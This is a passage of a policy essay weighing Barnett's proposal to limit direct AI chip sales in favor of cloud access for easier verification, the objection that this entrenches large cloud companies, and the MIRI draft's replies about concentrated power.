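
Governments could preserve concentration through policy. Barnett proposes that they limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large, trackable data centers.

The objection is that this would protect some of the world's largest companies from competition. A university or start-up that could no longer buy chips would have to rent them, probably from a hyperscaler, which could then charge more. Some customers would depend on a direct rival, as Anthropic already does when it rents from Google. Governments that relied on five companies to count the world's chips would find it harder to regulate them or break them up.

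Barnett's own paper strengthens the objection. According to the paper, AI companies are likely to gain political and economic power and lobby against restraint, and their influence would make states more likely to refuse international verification. A sales rule that enriched the largest companies could therefore make a verification agreement harder to reach, even if it made chips easier to count.

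The best reply is that a verifier needs chips to be in known places, and who owns them matters much less. Fifty small companies could each keep 2,000 of their own chips in the same registered building, and the building's operator could report the hardware. The MIRI draft would treat small clusters in much the same way. Governments could also require large cloud companies to rent to competitors on equal terms. Small owners would lose some control over their machines under these measures, but they would not have to become customers of Google or Microsoft.

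The MIRI draft responds more broadly to the objection that centralizing and monitoring chips would concentrate power. It argues that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. The power to monitor chips seems modest by comparison, and governments could limit it through narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control.

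This defense works only for an agreement that stops superintelligence. If governments merely restricted chip sales to make a future agreement easier, the largest companies would gain customers and keep developing more capable models. Registering small buyers' chips would avoid that problem, but the verifier would have many more sites to visit.
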